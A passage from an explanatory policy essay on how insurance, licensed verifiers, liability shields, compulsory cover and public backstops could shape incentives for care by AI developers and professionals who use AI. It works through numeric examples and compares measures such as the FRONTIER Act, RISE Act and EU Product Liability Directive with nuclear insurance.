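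An insurer that required proof of review might also lose the customer. Suppose it charges the accounting firm $35,000 on condition that the firm proves it reviews its answers. The firm also pays the accountant $40,000, for a total of $75,000. A competitor offers the same cover for $65,000 without requiring proof. The firm switches, stops the review and saves $10,000. The competitor will lose an average of $35,000 a year on the firm, but may not learn this from its claims for more than two years.

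Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that insurers have to assess risk accurately because they lose money if they charge too little. That is true of the company in the long run, but the manager who sold the policy may have collected a bonus and left by then. Trout notes that some scholars suspect underwriters sometimes charge too little for risks whose claims arrive slowly for this reason. Schwarcz and Wolff found that cyber insurers kept their assessments light partly to avoid annoying clients.

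### Compulsory cover

Weil and colleagues recommended in 2024 that lawmakers require insurance for certain uses of AI. Weil's newer proposal targets developers of the most advanced models. The government would set minimum cover and check that insurers can pay, while insurers would judge the models' safety. A major change, such as a large new training run, would trigger a new assessment during the policy year.

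Among deployers, such a law would do the most good at companies like the drug-dose startup, provided that insurers charged them according to risk. It could do harm at a large hospital that now pays all its own claims. Such a hospital has the same reason as the accounting firm to pay for review, and forcing it to buy full cover at a flat premium would remove that reason.

Trout wants to stop the biggest AI developers from insuring themselves through companies they own. His argument is stronger for these developers than for a solvent hospital that occasionally misses a tumor, because a developer could cause a catastrophe far larger than it could pay for, and an insurer it owns would do little to correct its overconfidence.

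He also contrasts two designs for a mandate. The first covers many developers and deployers and all kinds of harm, with limits of around $100 million and many exclusions. He thinks this would achieve little, because insurers would give each policyholder little attention and wait for claims. The second covers a handful of developers for named catastrophes, with limits of $2 billion or more, and doesn't let insurers exclude those catastrophes. Insurers would then have too much at stake to wait for claims. A mandate for every clinic and law firm that uses AI would look much more like the first, weaker design.

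Many professionals already have to carry malpractice insurance, so a lawmaker might only need to require that the policy cover AI. Without such a rule, a policy could satisfy the mandate and still exclude AI. CSIS cites a report in The Information that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests for AI exclusions. The rules for English solicitors already prevent AI exclusions by limiting what insurers can exclude, but they also stop insurers from enforcing a firm's promise to check AI output.

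### Licensed verifiers

Several American proposals rely on independent verification organizations. The government would set safety goals and license private organizations to check whether AI companies meet them. Supporters argue that these verifiers would understand the technology better than an agency and could update their standards faster.

As introduced in July, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers to audit how they manage risk, according to Weil. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reports that an earlier draft required audits twice a year and protected the verifiers from liability. Connecticut has passed a law that lets the state approve up to five verifiers in a pilot scheme.

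Weil's main objection is that developers would choose and pay their verifiers, the same conflict of interest that critics see in certifiers of AI agents. The government could revoke a lenient verifier's license, but it would need the expertise it was trying to do without in order to notice the leniency. Protecting verifiers from lawsuits would make the conflict of interest worse, since a verifier that approved a dangerous system would have even less to lose.

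CSIS supports licensed verifiers for a different reason: insurers can't see how their customers use AI. This seems the better argument for verifiers when professionals use AI. In the accounting example, the firm would gain $30,000 a year from proving that it reviews its answers. If a verifier charged $10,000 to confirm this, the firm would spend $50,000 on review and verification together, and the insurer could give it a $60,000 discount and still be better off. The verifier would answer to an insurer with money at stake, as Weil also suggests.

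Small practices might be left out, by the same calculation. A practice a tenth of the size would spend $4,000 on review to prevent $7,000 of damages, and the $3,000 difference wouldn't cover a verifier's $10,000 fee. Verification would have to be nearly automatic to reach the solo practitioners who make up much of medicine and law.

### Legal protection for certified systems

Certification becomes riskier when it also protects a company in court. California's SB 813 would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private organization. Weil objects that developers would then do whatever qualified them for this protection, even if another precaution would prevent more harm.

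Partial protection can have the same effect. Suppose the accounting firm has no insurance but has a certificate that halves the damages it can expect to pay. It now expects to pay $50,000 a year without review and $15,000 with it. Review therefore saves the firm $35,000 but costs $40,000, so the firm drops it. Its clients then suffer $70,000 more harm a year than they did before the firm was certified.

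The protection would not do this damage if the certificate required the review and someone checked that it took place. A 2010 report for MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, examined a similar protection for physicians who follow evidence-based guidelines and listed it among the less tested malpractice reforms. Unlike a treatment guideline, which can stay valid for years, an AI certificate may describe a version that nobody uses any more.

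The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect developers instead of deployers. VentureBeat (2025) describes it as a conditional liability shield for developers that publish information about how they trained and specified their models. The bill covers AI that professionals use to serve clients, and those professionals would remain responsible for their own advice.

A physician would then have more reason to check the output, but the developer would have less reason to improve it. Suppose a fault costs each of 1,000 clinics $5,000 a year, and the developer could fix it for $1 million. The fix would prevent $5 million of damage a year, but no single clinic would pay for it. The required disclosures would help only if clinics or their insurers used them to switch to better models.

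The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective system won't have to prove that the developer was negligent. The directive covers physical and psychological injury but not purely financial losses, so it will help a misdiagnosed patient more than a client who loses money over a badly drafted contract. It doesn't require developers to buy insurance.

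The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would also increase developers' liability, in this case for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Transformer reports that neither the SAFE AI Act nor the FRONTIER Act was law as of December 4.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who would have more or less reason to take care |
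|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Not law | More for the largest developers, if audits are strict |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | More for developers |
| RISE Act | Introduced in 2025; lapses in January if Congress hasn't passed it | Less for developers, more for professionals |
| California SB 813 | Failed | Less for certified developers, beyond what the certificate required |
| Connecticut pilot | Enacted in spring 2026 | Depends on how much courts favor certified companies |
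| Virginia | State commission told to study verifiers | No change yet |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies to products sold after December 9, 2026 | More for developers |

### What nuclear insurance did

The usual model for insuring AI catastrophes is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed when no insurer would cover a nuclear plant alone. Insurers formed pools to provide the first layer of cover. Since 1975, the owners of all US reactors have also had to contribute after a major accident at any of them.

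Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, thinks nuclear insurance worked well and wants something similar for AI. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers harm to the public, employs nuclear engineers to inspect the plants and adjusts premiums based on what they find. Plant owners also have a mutual insurer, which covers only members of the industry's own safety institute. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the federal regulator, which helped force out the chief executive and chief operating officer.

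It is hard to know how much credit insurers deserve for the safety record. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 happened at an insured plant, and Trout's later article concedes that skeptics have a point about this. The owners founded the institute and the mutual only after that accident, although they had already been subject to the shared payments for four years. The federal regulator could also close a plant, but no private insurer can close a hospital.

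Trout would make the developer alone liable for AI accidents that cause or nearly cause a catastrophe, without proof of fault and up to a fixed cap. Ordinary malpractice would be unaffected. The change would make catastrophic accidents easier to insure, but their victims couldn't sue a hospital whose staff had ignored obvious warnings.

### A public backstop for shared failures

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar federal backstop for correlated AI losses and introduce it in stages. Weil also mentions the federal terrorism insurance program, under which the government shares the cost of extreme attacks up to a total of $100 billion a year.

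A backstop could weaken an insurer's incentive to prevent the failures that the backstop covers. Take the insurer described earlier, with 10,000 policyholders who all use one model. A serious flaw appears in one year out of 50 and raises that year's claims from about $31 million to $746 million. If the insurer could halve the chance of a flaw by spending $5 million a year on tests, it would save an average of $7.2 million a year in claims, so it would pay for the tests. If the government covered all losses above $100 million without charge, the tests would save the insurer only $0.7 million a year, and it would stop testing. To keep the tests worthwhile for the insurer, the government would have to leave it with about two-thirds of the losses above $100 million.

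This comparison makes the backstop look slightly worse than it is, because without it many insurers would exclude shared failures and lose nothing from them. An insurer that has to pay the first $100 million has some reason to look for flaws. The government could also charge for its protection, but a flat fee would do little for safety. Trout expects the worst moral hazard from compensation funds such as the one for oil spills, which collects the same tax on every barrel however careful the company is.

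The MedPAC report lists a more promising but untested idea, in which the government subsidizes reinsurance only for those who meet patient safety goals. For AI, the government could offer cheap reinsurance to malpractice insurers on condition that they test each widely used model after every major update and share the results. Nuclear insurers can inspect every American plant because there are so few. Too many clinics use AI for insurers to inspect them all, but insurers could test the few models that most clinics depend on.
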